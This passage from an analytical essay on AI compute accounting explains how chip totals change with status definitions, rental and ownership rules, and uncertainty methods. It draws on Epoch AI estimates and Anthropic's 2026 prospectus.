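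If a limit covers only running chips, a company near the limit gains by relabelling some of them as spares. It only has to edit a spreadsheet, and it can put the chips back to work later. A company trying to impress investors has the opposite incentive, and may count chips that are broken or still in boxes. Counting chips of every status removes the gain from relabelling, but not the gain from hiding chips or reporting ones that don't exist.

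Stored chips may also be a more immediate concern than stored tanks. If Nvidia's claim about Vera Rubin is right, a prepared customer can bring a delivery into use in about a month. But chips need powered space in a data centre, as missiles need launchers. Ten thousand GB200 packages would need about 25 megawatts of facility power. A large store of spares is less worrying if the holder has no spare power capacity, and inspectors would have to verify both the stored chips and the available power (see "How could a declared total be checked?").

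### One fleet, five totals

Suppose that a company has received 100,000 chips of one model and still has all of them on the reporting date:

| Status | Chips |
|---|---|
| Running | 78,000 |
| Idle, with power | 6,000 |
| Awaiting power | 9,000 |
| Spare | 3,000 |
| In repair | 2,000 |
| Withdrawn from use (retired) | 2,000 |
| Total | 100,000 |

Different people would take different totals from this table:

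| Who is counting, and what they want to know | Statuses included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher using sales data: how many did the company buy? | all | 100,000 |
| The company's asset manager: how many does it still plan to use? | all except withdrawn | 98,000 |
| A press officer: how many will the data centres hold when the power arrives? | running, idle, awaiting power | 93,000 |
| An engineer: how many could take a job today? | running, idle | 84,000 |
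| A sales manager: how many are busy? | running | 78,000 |

The largest total is 28% above the smallest, which is enough to reverse a ranking. A rival with 90,000 chips, of which 88,000 are running or idle, has fewer chips in total but more capacity available today.

Mixing the totals can also overstate growth. If the company reports 78,000 running chips this year and 115,000 chips held next year, it appears to have grown by 47%. Comparing all the chips it held in each year gives growth of 15%.

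The best headline total is 100,000, with the status table beside it. This total changes only when a chip arrives or leaves, and both events produce documents such as delivery notes and sales invoices. The smaller totals also change whenever someone moves a chip from one category to another. To compare current capacity, readers can add the running and idle chips to get 84,000, which we can call installed capacity.

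Leading with 100,000 can mislead readers, because that total includes 2,000 chips the company has given up on and another 14,000 that it can't use today. People often quote a headline figure without its table, so some readers will overestimate the company's capacity by 19%. Leading with 84,000 would avoid this, but it would make a poor basis for a limit, because a holder could reduce it by unplugging machines before the reporting date. A company writing only for the public could reasonably give both figures in the same sentence, such as "100,000 chips held, of which 84,000 installed".

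The breakdown also helps a regulator spot some relabelling. At an annual failure rate of 9%, about 585 of the 78,000 running chips would fail each month. The 3,000 spares would last five months, which is plausible. With 2,000 chips in repair, the average chip would be away for more than three months, which is long enough to ask about. If the company relabelled its 6,000 idle chips as spares, it would have 9,000 spares, enough for more than fifteen months. It might have a good reason to hold that many, such as a chip model going out of production, but the regulator would know to ask for it.

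For the breakdown to work, each chip needs exactly one status. These definitions would be enough for most fleets:

- Running: powered, with a job or a customer for most of the month.
- Idle: powered and working, but without a job or a customer for most of the month.
- Awaiting installation: delivered and intended for a particular site, but not yet in operation. The holder should state how many lack only power or a building.
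- Spare: working and unpowered, kept to replace chips that fail.
- In repair: faulty, with a repair or replacement under way.
- Retired: withdrawn from use, but not yet sold or destroyed.

Here, a reserved chip counts as running even if the customer doesn't use it (for which of the two companies should report it, see "Who reports a chip that is rented out?"). Holders count chips from delivery, so while chips are at the factory, in transit or with a server assembler, whoever has them at the time should declare them. Otherwise, the holders' totals would add up to less than the number of chips sold, even if every company counted correctly.

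Companies may not want to publish all six numbers, because revealing a large idle stock would weaken their position in price negotiations with customers. They could give a regulator the full table and publish only the total held and the installed capacity. Those two numbers would be enough for outsiders to tell how much of a company's growth is already installed and how much is still waiting to be installed.

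## Who reports a chip that is rented out?

Amazon owns and maintains the Trainium2 chips at its Indiana campus, but Anthropic decides what they compute. Either company could truthfully include them in its total. The sum of their totals counts the chips twice if both include them and omits them if neither does. A rule for who reports rented chips matters a great deal because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

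### Owner, operator, contract holder and user

Up to four parties can have a claim on the same chip:

- The legal owner holds title to the chip and could sell it.
- The operator powers and maintains the chip, and could switch it off.
- The contract holder has bought the right to the chip's computing time, and may be able to sell that right to someone else.
- The user decides what the chip computes.

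When Meta trains a model on its own chips in its own data centre, it has all four roles. In an ordinary cloud rental, the cloud company is the owner and operator, and the customer is the contract holder and user.

Some companies rent chips and then rent them out again. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds (AI cloud companies like CoreWeave) and rents it to its own customers. Microsoft and its customer each hold a contract for such a chip, but only the customer can run work on it.

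### Counting the same chip three times

Suppose a cloud company, A, rents 400,000 H100e of chips to a developer, B, and 100,000 H100e to another cloud company, C. C also rents 250,000 H100e to B.

| | Owns | Rents from others | Rents to others | Can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Cloud C | 200 | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| Developer B | 0 | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| Total | 1,200 | 750 | 750 | 1,200 |

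The last column is what each company owns, plus what it rents from others, minus what it rents to others. It adds up to 1,200, the same as the first column, because every chip has one owner and one final user.

If each company instead reports everything it has access to, A reports 1,000, C reports 300 and B reports 650. The sum is 1,950, and the excess of 750 equals the amount rented.

Leaving B out of the sum because it owns nothing doesn't fully solve the problem. A and C would still add up to 1,300, because both count the 100 chips that C rents from A. At least 50 of those 100 were originally in all three totals, because C rents out 250 chips to B but owns only 200.

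Undercounting is just as easy. If each company reports only the chips that it both owns and uses, A reports 500, B reports none and C reports at most 50, so more than half of the chips are left out of the count.

To see the effect of all four roles, suppose also that a finance company legally owns 300 of the chips A runs, and that A runs B's models for its own customers on 100 of the 500 chips it kept.

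| Who counts the chip | Finance company | Cloud A | Cloud C | Developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | 300 | 700 | 200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Operator | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Last contract holder, or the operator if it kept the chip | 0 | 500 | 50 | 650 | 1,200 |
| User, if that means the developer whose model is running | 0 | 400 | 50 | 750 | 1,200 |

A's total ranges from 400 to 1,000, and B's from 0 to 750. The world total is the same in every row, so any of these rules works for calculating that total, as long as every company follows the same one.

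### Epoch AI's two datasets

Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company in its dataset of chip owners and to the developer renting it in its dataset of chip users. In the user dataset, it also subtracts the chip from what the cloud company's own laboratory can use, so the Google chips that Anthropic rents count toward Anthropic and not toward Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI's data on chip owners is meant to show which companies control the world's AI compute, so Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria and advises against using the figures to value a company's assets. Its rule is closer to the operator row in the table above than to the legal owner row.

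SpaceX shows how the two datasets differ. According to Epoch AI, its Colossus 1 and 2 data centres had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. A count by owner assigns the full total to SpaceX. A count by user assigns about 1.1 million to its laboratory SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 was already in service, and the rest to Anthropic. Adding SpaceX's figure as an owner to Anthropic's figure as a user would count Colossus 1 twice.

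Google is now in the same position as cloud C. It rents TPUs to Anthropic, and its contract to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX began in October 2026.

### Joint ventures and finance companies

Technology companies often share ownership of a data centre with outside investors, through a joint venture or a company that exists only to hold the assets. Epoch AI says that some of xAI's data centres are owned this way, and that Hyperion, which Meta is building, will be too. Epoch AI counts the chips in such data centres under the technology company.

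Anthropic's TPUs are a more complicated case. Augment Pulse's newsletter *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed from the Record* described a plan for a special-purpose company to borrow roughly $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in four US states. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging the debt. Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the company now exists and has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, the chip company that works with Google on TPUs, has guaranteed $29 billion of it, and the details are spread across the filings of four other companies.

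If these reports are right, a register of legal owners would list billions of dollars' worth of TPUs under a company that does no AI work. Anthropic should count the chips because it can run work on them, even if they don't appear on its balance sheet. The lenders and Broadcom shouldn't count them, because they have money at risk but can't run anything on the chips.

### Laboratories inside Google and Meta

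Google DeepMind has no rental contract that would show how many of Google's chips it has. Epoch AI has to estimate its share:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 69%, or 3.42 million, were running.
2. About half of Google's compute went to its cloud business, according to its chief financial officer.
3. DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of the cloud half, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through the cloud, and perhaps 57% of the other half.
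4. DeepMind's share of the whole was therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, which gives about 1.58 million H100e.

The 90% interval for that share runs from 32% to 67%. DeepMind's total also depends on whether it includes the chips that serve Gemini to business customers. Without them, it would fall by about 600,000 H100e, to just under 1 million. One table could correctly list these chips under "Google Cloud" and another under "Google DeepMind".

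Outside evidence doesn't settle the share. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. That would leave only a tenth for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business, which seems too little. Epoch AI also finds the two figures hard to reconcile. One of them may be wrong, or they may use different units.

Meta's chips are hard to divide between its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, because both run on the same kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory accounts for about 52% of Meta's running chips, with a 90% interval of 33% to 81%.

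Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business". The laboratory could still have received more than half of the chips. Suppose 70% of the spending was on AI and 51% on the core business. Everything outside AI was core business, which accounts for 30 of the 51 percentage points. Recommendation systems then got the other 21 points, or 30% of the AI spending, which leaves up to 70% for the laboratory.

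Google and Meta could replace these guesses with measurements. Each should declare its whole fleet once, then state what share of the month's chip-hours went to its laboratory, to outside customers and to other products. Each should also give a rule for classifying work that fits two of these categories, such as Gemini for businesses.

### Short rentals and unused reservations

Short rentals are a large part of some developers' compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that $5 billion of capacity came from short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than multiyear contracts, so they probably provided less than half of the chips, but a count that left them out would still be much too low.

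For rentals that start or end during the month, a monthly average is a better measure than a count on a single day. Suppose a developer with no other chips rents 120,000 from 22 to 31 December. In a count on 31 December, it would report all 120,000, though it had them for only 10 days. Averaged over the month, it would report 120,000 × 10 ÷ 31, or about 38,700, and the cloud company or its other customers would count the remaining 81,300.

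A developer may also reserve chips and leave them idle. Epoch AI counts these toward the developer, because it defines "used" as available for use. That seems right, since the developer could start a job on them at any time. Sometimes the cloud company sells the idle hours to another customer but keeps the right to take the chips back. The chips should still count toward the developer, who can reclaim them.

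A promise to spend money, by contrast, does not by itself add to a company's stock of chips. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to minimum payments to Google. A draft of its prospectus seen by Reuters (2026) states: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic would owe that difference whether or not Google had any particular chip reserved for it.

### Models served on a partner's cloud

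A business can buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft, or to Anthropic's from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company runs the model on its own chips and shares the revenue with the developer. Whether those chips count as the developer's compute is debatable, and the two developers have had different arrangements:

| | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic's models on partners' clouds |
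|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the compute? | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| What revenue does the developer record? | 20% of sales before 2026, and none since a new agreement in April 2026 | all of it, with the partner's share as an expense |
| Does Epoch AI count the chips as the developer's? | no | yes |
| Estimated size | up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet | roughly 10% of Anthropic's total |

Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and says that the choice may change its estimates by around 10–25%.

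Epoch AI bases its 10% estimate for Anthropic on revenue. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue in 2025, which was 8% of its total revenue of $4.5 billion. If partners keep 20% to 40% of the revenue from their sales, those sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. Less than half of Anthropic's compute went to serving customers, so the chips used for those sales made up about 10% of Anthropic's total.

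The $1 billion is near the low end of the range. At $1.8 billion, sales through partners would be 40% of revenue, and the chips could be almost 20% of Anthropic's compute. These sales may also have become more important since then. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that applying its own accounting rules to Anthropic would reduce Anthropic's annualized revenue from $30 billion to $22 billion.

Using a different rule for each company affects the comparison between them. The central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, or 68% as much:

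- If neither developer counts partners' chips, Anthropic falls to about 1.07 million, which is 62% of OpenAI's total.
- If both do, OpenAI could rise to as much as 2.18 million, and Anthropic would have 55% of that.

Both calculations assume that the 1.19 million includes partners' chips. But that estimate is based on a power figure from OpenAI's memo to investors, and OpenAI may have left partners' chips out of the figure.

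A cloud company may use chips to serve a developer's model to its own customers. The best reason to exclude these chips from the developer's total is that the developer may lack operational control of them, as Epoch AI points out, and so be unable to move them to research or other work. Anthropic pays for such chips at Amazon, but if Amazon's customers stopped asking for Claude, Amazon might well decide how to use them next. Someone studying how much compute the world uses for Claude would want to include them, so the developer should report them on a separate line. The cloud company should keep them in its own total.

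### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It most recently amended the filing on 17 November, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing contains unusually detailed information about a developer's contracts, but it is not a declaration of chips.

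Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainiums, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, and treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The October filing gave no capacity in gigawatts and no percentage for each kind of chip. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use.

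The filing has much more on future payments. These are some of the contracts, as Tom's Hardware describes them:

| Supplier | Commitment | Situation in late October 2026 | Can Anthropic end it early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs, on five-year leases | some chips running, more from 2027 | only on default |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion by April 2036 | period began in May | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
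| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | full capacity expected in December | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | period starts in November | only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| Lambda, a neocloud | about $41.3 billion, into 2034 | $34.9 billion depends on Lambda leasing a building | partly, if Lambda doesn't get the building in time |
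| AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | first chips due in 2027 | only if AMD breaks the contract |

Anthropic had not yet received any chips under the Microsoft and AMD commitments, and most of the Lambda capacity still needed a building. The SpaceXAI contract was providing chips, but it is one of the easiest to cancel. The size of a commitment is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic has now, and a contract that is hard to cancel may currently provide fewer chips than one that is easy to cancel.

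Published totals also changed much faster than any fleet could:

- On 29 September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion with six partners, based on a confidential draft.
- After the public filing in October, Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion, because Anthropic had left its own total blank.
- On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the total as $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).
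- On 10 November, it was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

The last figure came six weeks after the first and is 74% higher. Part of the rise comes from larger contracts. The SpaceXAI maximum, for example, was $84.5 billion in the September draft. Part comes from differences in what each total includes, which is why IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned readers not to treat the September figure and a similar $807 billion estimate by MarketWatch as interchangeable.

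AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's newsletter, reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own $895.4 billion total was for arrangements that Anthropic could still end or that would begin only if certain conditions were met. National Law Review reports that the total also left out another $150–175 billion of possible payments under contracts without a fixed amount.

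Most of the money is also due in later years. Of the $900.9 billion, only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs through 2045, according to Observer. At the third quarter's rate of $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to spend the whole amount. Converting the total into chips as if it were one year's rent would overstate Anthropic's holdings about twentyfold.

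Another risk is counting the same capacity under two contracts. Reuters reports that Anthropic is moving from cloud rental toward dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. It may then sign one contract for a building and another for the chips inside. For instance, Cape Fear Advisors lists a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts that the data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver at a Kentucky campus in 2027 and 2028. Adding those megawatts to the power of any TPUs installed there would count the same capacity twice.

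Rented capacity should therefore enter a count when the customer can use it. For Anthropic's contract with Nscale, another neocloud, a suitable date is when Anthropic accepts the capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic pays only as Nscale delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it. If Anthropic recorded acceptance dates for each contract, it could work out its stock on any date.

### Borrowing the accountants' test for a lease

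Accountants already have to decide who controls a rented asset. The international standard IFRS 16 and its American counterpart, ASC 842, use nearly the same test. A contract contains a lease if the customer pays for the right to control an identified asset for a period of time. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and can direct how and for what purpose it is used.

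The word "identified" is hard to apply to cloud computing. An asset doesn't count as identified if the supplier can replace it throughout the contract and would benefit from doing so. A share of a larger asset's capacity doesn't count either, unless the share is physically distinct or makes up nearly all of the capacity.

Anthropic's rental of all of Colossus 1 would probably pass this test, as would a lease of particular TPU racks. An ordinary cloud rental would usually fail, because the cloud company can move the customer to another identical server. In the earlier example, B owns nothing and rents 650, so its total could be anything from 0 to 650 depending on how its contracts are worded, even if its engineers noticed no difference.

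Under accounting standards, customers can also leave leases of twelve months or less off the balance sheet, so this rule could omit many of the short rentals that Anthropic relied on in 2026.

Even without those exceptions, adding up balance sheets would count some chips twice. The customer records a "right-of-use asset", and under an operating lease the supplier also keeps the equipment on its own books. The useful part of the standard is its test of who can direct the asset's use.

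### Borrowing from emissions accounting

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used set of rules for corporate emissions, deals with shared ownership more directly. Its Corporate Standard lets a company choose between two approaches:

- Under equity share, the company reports a part of each operation's emissions equal to its share of the ownership.
- Under control, it reports all the emissions of the operations it controls and none from the others. Control can be financial, meaning that the company directs the operation's financial and operating policies to gain from them, or operational, meaning that it has full authority over how the operation runs.

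Suppose a technology company owns 20% of a joint venture with 100,000 chips and runs the site, while investors own the other 80%. If the two parties can each choose their own approach, four totals are possible:

| Technology company's approach | Investors' approach | Technology company reports | Investors report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Equity share | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
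| Operational control | Operational control | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | Equity share | 100,000 | 80,000 | 180,000 |
| Equity share | Operational control | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Letting each company choose how to count is tolerable if people mostly compare each company with its own past, but it would make a total across companies unreliable. Equity share is also misleading for compute. The technology company may be able to train a model on all 100,000 chips, and reporting only its share of 20,000 would hide that.

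Here is how each rule would assign the chips in the cases above:

| Case | Lease test | Operational control | Equity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rents an entire site | developer | whoever sets the operating policies | the site's owners |
| A developer rents ordinary cloud servers | cloud company | cloud company | cloud company |
| A finance company leases chips to a developer | developer | whoever runs the machines | the finance company's investors |
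| A laboratory uses its parent's chips | no answer, without a contract | parent | parent |
| A developer reserves a whole cluster and leaves it idle | developer | usually the cloud company | cloud company |
| A cloud company serves a developer's model | probably the cloud company | cloud company | cloud company |

None of them counts chips in an ordinary cloud rental as the developer's, so none would produce a sensible total for a company like OpenAI. But the Protocol's system of scopes would. It separates a company's direct emissions (scope 1) from those of the electricity it buys (scope 2) and those of the rest of its supply chain (scope 3). The same emissions can appear in a power station's scope 1 and a customer's scope 2 without confusion, because nobody is supposed to add the two.

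### Separate lines for rented chips

Compute declarations could use the same idea. Each company would report the chips it operates, the capacity it rents from others and the capacity it rents to others, then calculate what it can use:

capacity available = chips operated + rented from others − rented to others

When every company reports, the rented amounts cancel and the available capacity adds up to the number of chips operated, as it did for A, B and C. If a supplier or customer doesn't report, the other company's report still shows how much is missing.

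The operator is the best party to report the chip itself. It has the chips in its building and knows their model, while a customer that buys computing time may not know exactly how many chips there are or who owns them. A finance company that leases out chips would appear only in a note. For a joint venture, whoever runs the site would report all the chips and list the other investors' shares in the same note.

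Developers would report available capacity first, because that is what they can use to train and run models. They should still publish the other lines, since a company can change its role without gaining any capacity. If Anthropic moved 100,000 chips' worth of work from Amazon's cloud to leased TPUs of equal speed that it ran itself, its operated chips would rise and its rented capacity would fall by the same amount.

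Cloud companies may object that a line for each customer would expose confidential contracts. They could publish a single figure for everything they rent out and give the customers' names to a regulator. That would prevent double counting in a world total, but readers couldn't tell which developer was using a particular cloud company's chips unless the developer named its suppliers, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

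## How should uncertainty be stated?

A compute total can be wrong because the chip count is wrong (measurement error) or because the capacity assigned to each chip is wrong (conversion error). It can also mislead because it covers something other than what the reader has in mind (definition error). Better evidence reduces measurement and conversion errors, but only a clearer description reduces definition errors. A good declaration therefore gives a range for each uncertain number and a separate total for each thing a reader might want to count.

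### Why one range can't cover everything

Estimates of Huawei's sales have both measurement error, in the number of chips, and conversion error, in the H100e per chip. Three of the four sources in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimate that Huawei shipped 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. The fourth, the Financial Times, estimates 200,000. Published figures for the chip's variants imply 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e per chip, so 400,000 chips could equal 113,000 to 162,000 H100e. Unless the Financial Times is right, the conversion adds more error than the count does.

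Measurement error can also affect the estimated mix of chip models without much affecting the estimated number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch decided in January 2026 that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. Its revised estimate has only 5% more TPUs but 36% more computing capacity. A narrow interval for the number of chips therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow one for H100e.

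An interval works for both kinds of error because each concerns a true value that the estimator doesn't know. Huawei shipped a definite number of chips, and each variant has a definite speed. According to the glossary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, the probability attached to an interval is "based on the information available". Two researchers with different information can therefore give different intervals for the same fleet without either making a mistake.

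Definition error needs different treatment, as CoreWeave's fleet shows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners gives two totals for the end of 2025:

| What the total covers | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in operation | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 |
| The same, plus GPUs bought but awaiting power | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 |

The intervals don't overlap, but both can be right. Merging them into "758,000 to 866,000" would suggest that the total could be 808,000, which lies outside both. More research also couldn't remove the part of the merged range's width that comes from not having decided what to count. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, calls this "definitional uncertainty" and describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement. Reporting two labelled totals, each with its own interval, avoids the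 problem.

Uncertainty is harder to state when a researcher has to interpret someone else's words. Epoch's interval for OpenAI includes a 10% chance that the company meant facility power instead of IT power. Using a probability is reasonable here because OpenAI meant one or the other, but separate totals for each meaning would be more useful. If OpenAI later clarified its figure, readers could pick the right total, but they couldn't easily remove the wrong reading from a blended interval.

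### How Monte Carlo estimation works

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing revenue by price, but it knows neither the exact revenue from each kind of chip nor the average price. Monte Carlo estimation accounts for this uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with different plausible inputs.

Take Hopper GPUs in Nvidia's financial year to January 2025. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI computing products. Epoch AI assumes that about 95–99% of such revenue came from hardware, attributes roughly 80% of sales in this period to the H100 and H200, and puts their average price in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000. A computer picks a value for each input and works out the number of chips. Here are three possible draws, in which the variation in Hopper's share is only an illustration:

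| Hardware's share of revenue | Hopper's share of hardware | Average price | Hoppers sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80% | $27,000 | 2.94 million |
| 98% | 78% | $31,000 | 2.52 million |
| 96% | 82% | $25,500 | 3.16 million |

The computer repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components reports 10,000 draws for those estimates. With that many, the median is about the 5,000th result, and the 90% interval runs from the 500th result to the 9,500th (the 5th and 95th percentiles).

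The draws are spread unevenly over each range. For prices, Epoch uses a log-normal distribution, in which a price is as likely to be above the middle value by a given factor as below it by the same factor. This puts the middle of the 2024 range at about $28,000, and prices near it come up more often than prices near the ends.

Sampling gives a narrower range than combining the extremes, because the lowest revenue and the highest price seldom occur in the same draw. If the price is uncertain by 12% and Hopper's share by 5%, and the two errors are independent, the result is uncertain by about √(12² + 5²) = 13%, rather than the 17% obtained by adding them. Even perfect knowledge of Hopper's share would only reduce the uncertainty from 13% to 12%, so a researcher with limited time would gain more from better price data.

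Taking more random draws does little to make an estimate more accurate. If the price range is bad, a million draws will smooth the percentiles but still give a bad answer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that its ranges involve some guesswork. The best way to check these guesses is to compare the results with a number that the model did not use.

### Testing the model against Nvidia's own figures

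Nvidia's chief executive gave such numbers in October 2025, for all Hopper and Blackwell chips shipped so far outside China. After halving his Blackwell figure, which counted dies, we can compare them with Epoch's central estimates:

| | Epoch's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
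| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The total number of chips matches best, partly because the undercount of Blackwells and the overcount of Hoppers cancel. These errors cancel less well in H100e, because each missing Blackwell counts as 2.53 and each extra Hopper as 1.

Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to them. That revenue would mean about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, too many to round to 4 million, but 4.2 million at $30,000 each. Epoch suggests that its revenue figure may include some server equipment, software or weaker GPUs, or that it assigned too little revenue to other generations.

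Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap. Epoch's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, and Huang said 6 million. Even if he had rounded up from 5.5 million, Nvidia would have shipped 2.75 million packages, still 8% more than in the model. Epoch offers these explanations:

- It may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.
- It prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but Nvidia also sells cheaper versions.
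- It may have overestimated the share of the more expensive GB300.
- Its Blackwell prices may be too high in general.

A rough calculation suggests that no single explanation is enough. The model's 300,000 extra Hoppers, at about $28,000 each, account for $8.4 billion. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, that money would buy about 215,000 Blackwells, less than half of the missing 460,000. For price alone to explain the gap, the average Blackwell would have to cost about $33,400, which is near the bottom of Epoch's range for the GB200 ($33,000 to $42,000) and below its range for the GB300 ($38,000 to $49,000). Smaller errors in both revenue and price seem more likely.

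The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit Nvidia's figure. In January 2026, Epoch found that its code was using higher prices than intended. Fixing this pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The adjustment was sensible, but Nvidia's 4 million is no longer an independent test of the model. Epoch left the Blackwell gap unresolved, so the 15% error is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy when there is no disclosure to correct it.

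Estimates for other makers can be much further off. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2s, based mainly on the size of two data-centre campuses and guesses about their share of the total. Amazon then announced 1.4 million. In Epoch's current documentation, a model of the campus evidence gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The central estimate is 36% too high, but the interval contains Amazon's figure. Quoting the central estimate alone would not have shown readers that a figure as low as Amazon's was plausible.

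### When two estimates share an error

Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a ranking is in doubt. Suppose that total chip sales are between 8 and 12 million, that company A bought 20–22% of them, and that company B bought 12–14%:

| Total sales | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1.60–1.76 million | 0.96–1.12 million |
| 10 million | 2.00–2.20 million | 1.20–1.40 million |
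| 12 million | 2.40–2.64 million | 1.44–1.68 million |
| Unknown (8–12 million) | 1.60–2.64 million | 0.96–1.68 million |

Whatever total sales were, A has between 43% and 83% more than B, even though their ranges in the last row overlap between 1.60 and 1.68 million. B can have 1.68 million only if total sales were 12 million, in which case A has at least 2.40 million.

When two companies' figures depend on the same uncertain total, their errors are correlated. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners warns readers about this, since Epoch calculates what Microsoft, Meta and others own as shares of one estimate of Nvidia's sales. The companies' intervals can therefore overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more chips. A publisher can solve this problem by giving an interval for the comparison itself, such as "A has 1.4 to 1.8 times as many chips as B". The overlap between OpenAI's and Google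 DeepMind's intervals is more serious, because the estimates depend mostly on different evidence, OpenAI's on its power and Google DeepMind's on Google's purchases of its own TPUs.

Correlation also matters when adding estimates together. Epoch AI gives these figures for what Google owned at the end of 2025:

| | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million |
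| TPUs | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million |
| Total, if the errors are independent | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Total, from adding the ends of the intervals | 4.96 million | 4.02–6.13 million |

Epoch's published range for Google's total is narrower than the sum of its TPU and GPU ranges, because Epoch draws the two numbers independently and an overestimate of one often offsets an underestimate of the other. Adding the two low ends and the two high ends would be right only if both estimates were always too high or too low together. Epoch calls independence a simplification and notes that the errors might be shared, or might offset each other even more if Google bought fewer GPUs whenever it bought more TPUs. Anyone reporting a total should therefore state which errors the estimator treated as independent.

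Growth rates can be more reliable than the totals they are calculated from, because an error that changes each total by the same factor cancels out. If OpenAI was reporting facility power in both 2024 and 2025, and its data centres were equally efficient in both years, its IT power would be lower than Epoch AI thinks in each year but would have grown by the same factor. Timing errors can cancel out when quarters are added together. If a researcher assigns a chip to the wrong quarter, one quarter's count will be too high and another's too low, but the total for the year may still be correct. This is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual estimates of chip components more than its quarterly ones.

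### What an exact inventory leaves uncertain

A company can look up its chips in its own records, so it has no need to estimate them from revenue or power. Even if a physical count matches those records (see "How could a declared total be checked?"), some parts of its total may be uncertain:

- **The counting date.** CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025. If all of it went to Blackwells, that was about 9,000 GPUs a week, or 23,000 H100e. Counting a week late would therefore shift the total by 3%, as much as the distance from Epoch's central estimate to either end of its interval. A company that counts different sites on different days should give the first and last dates.
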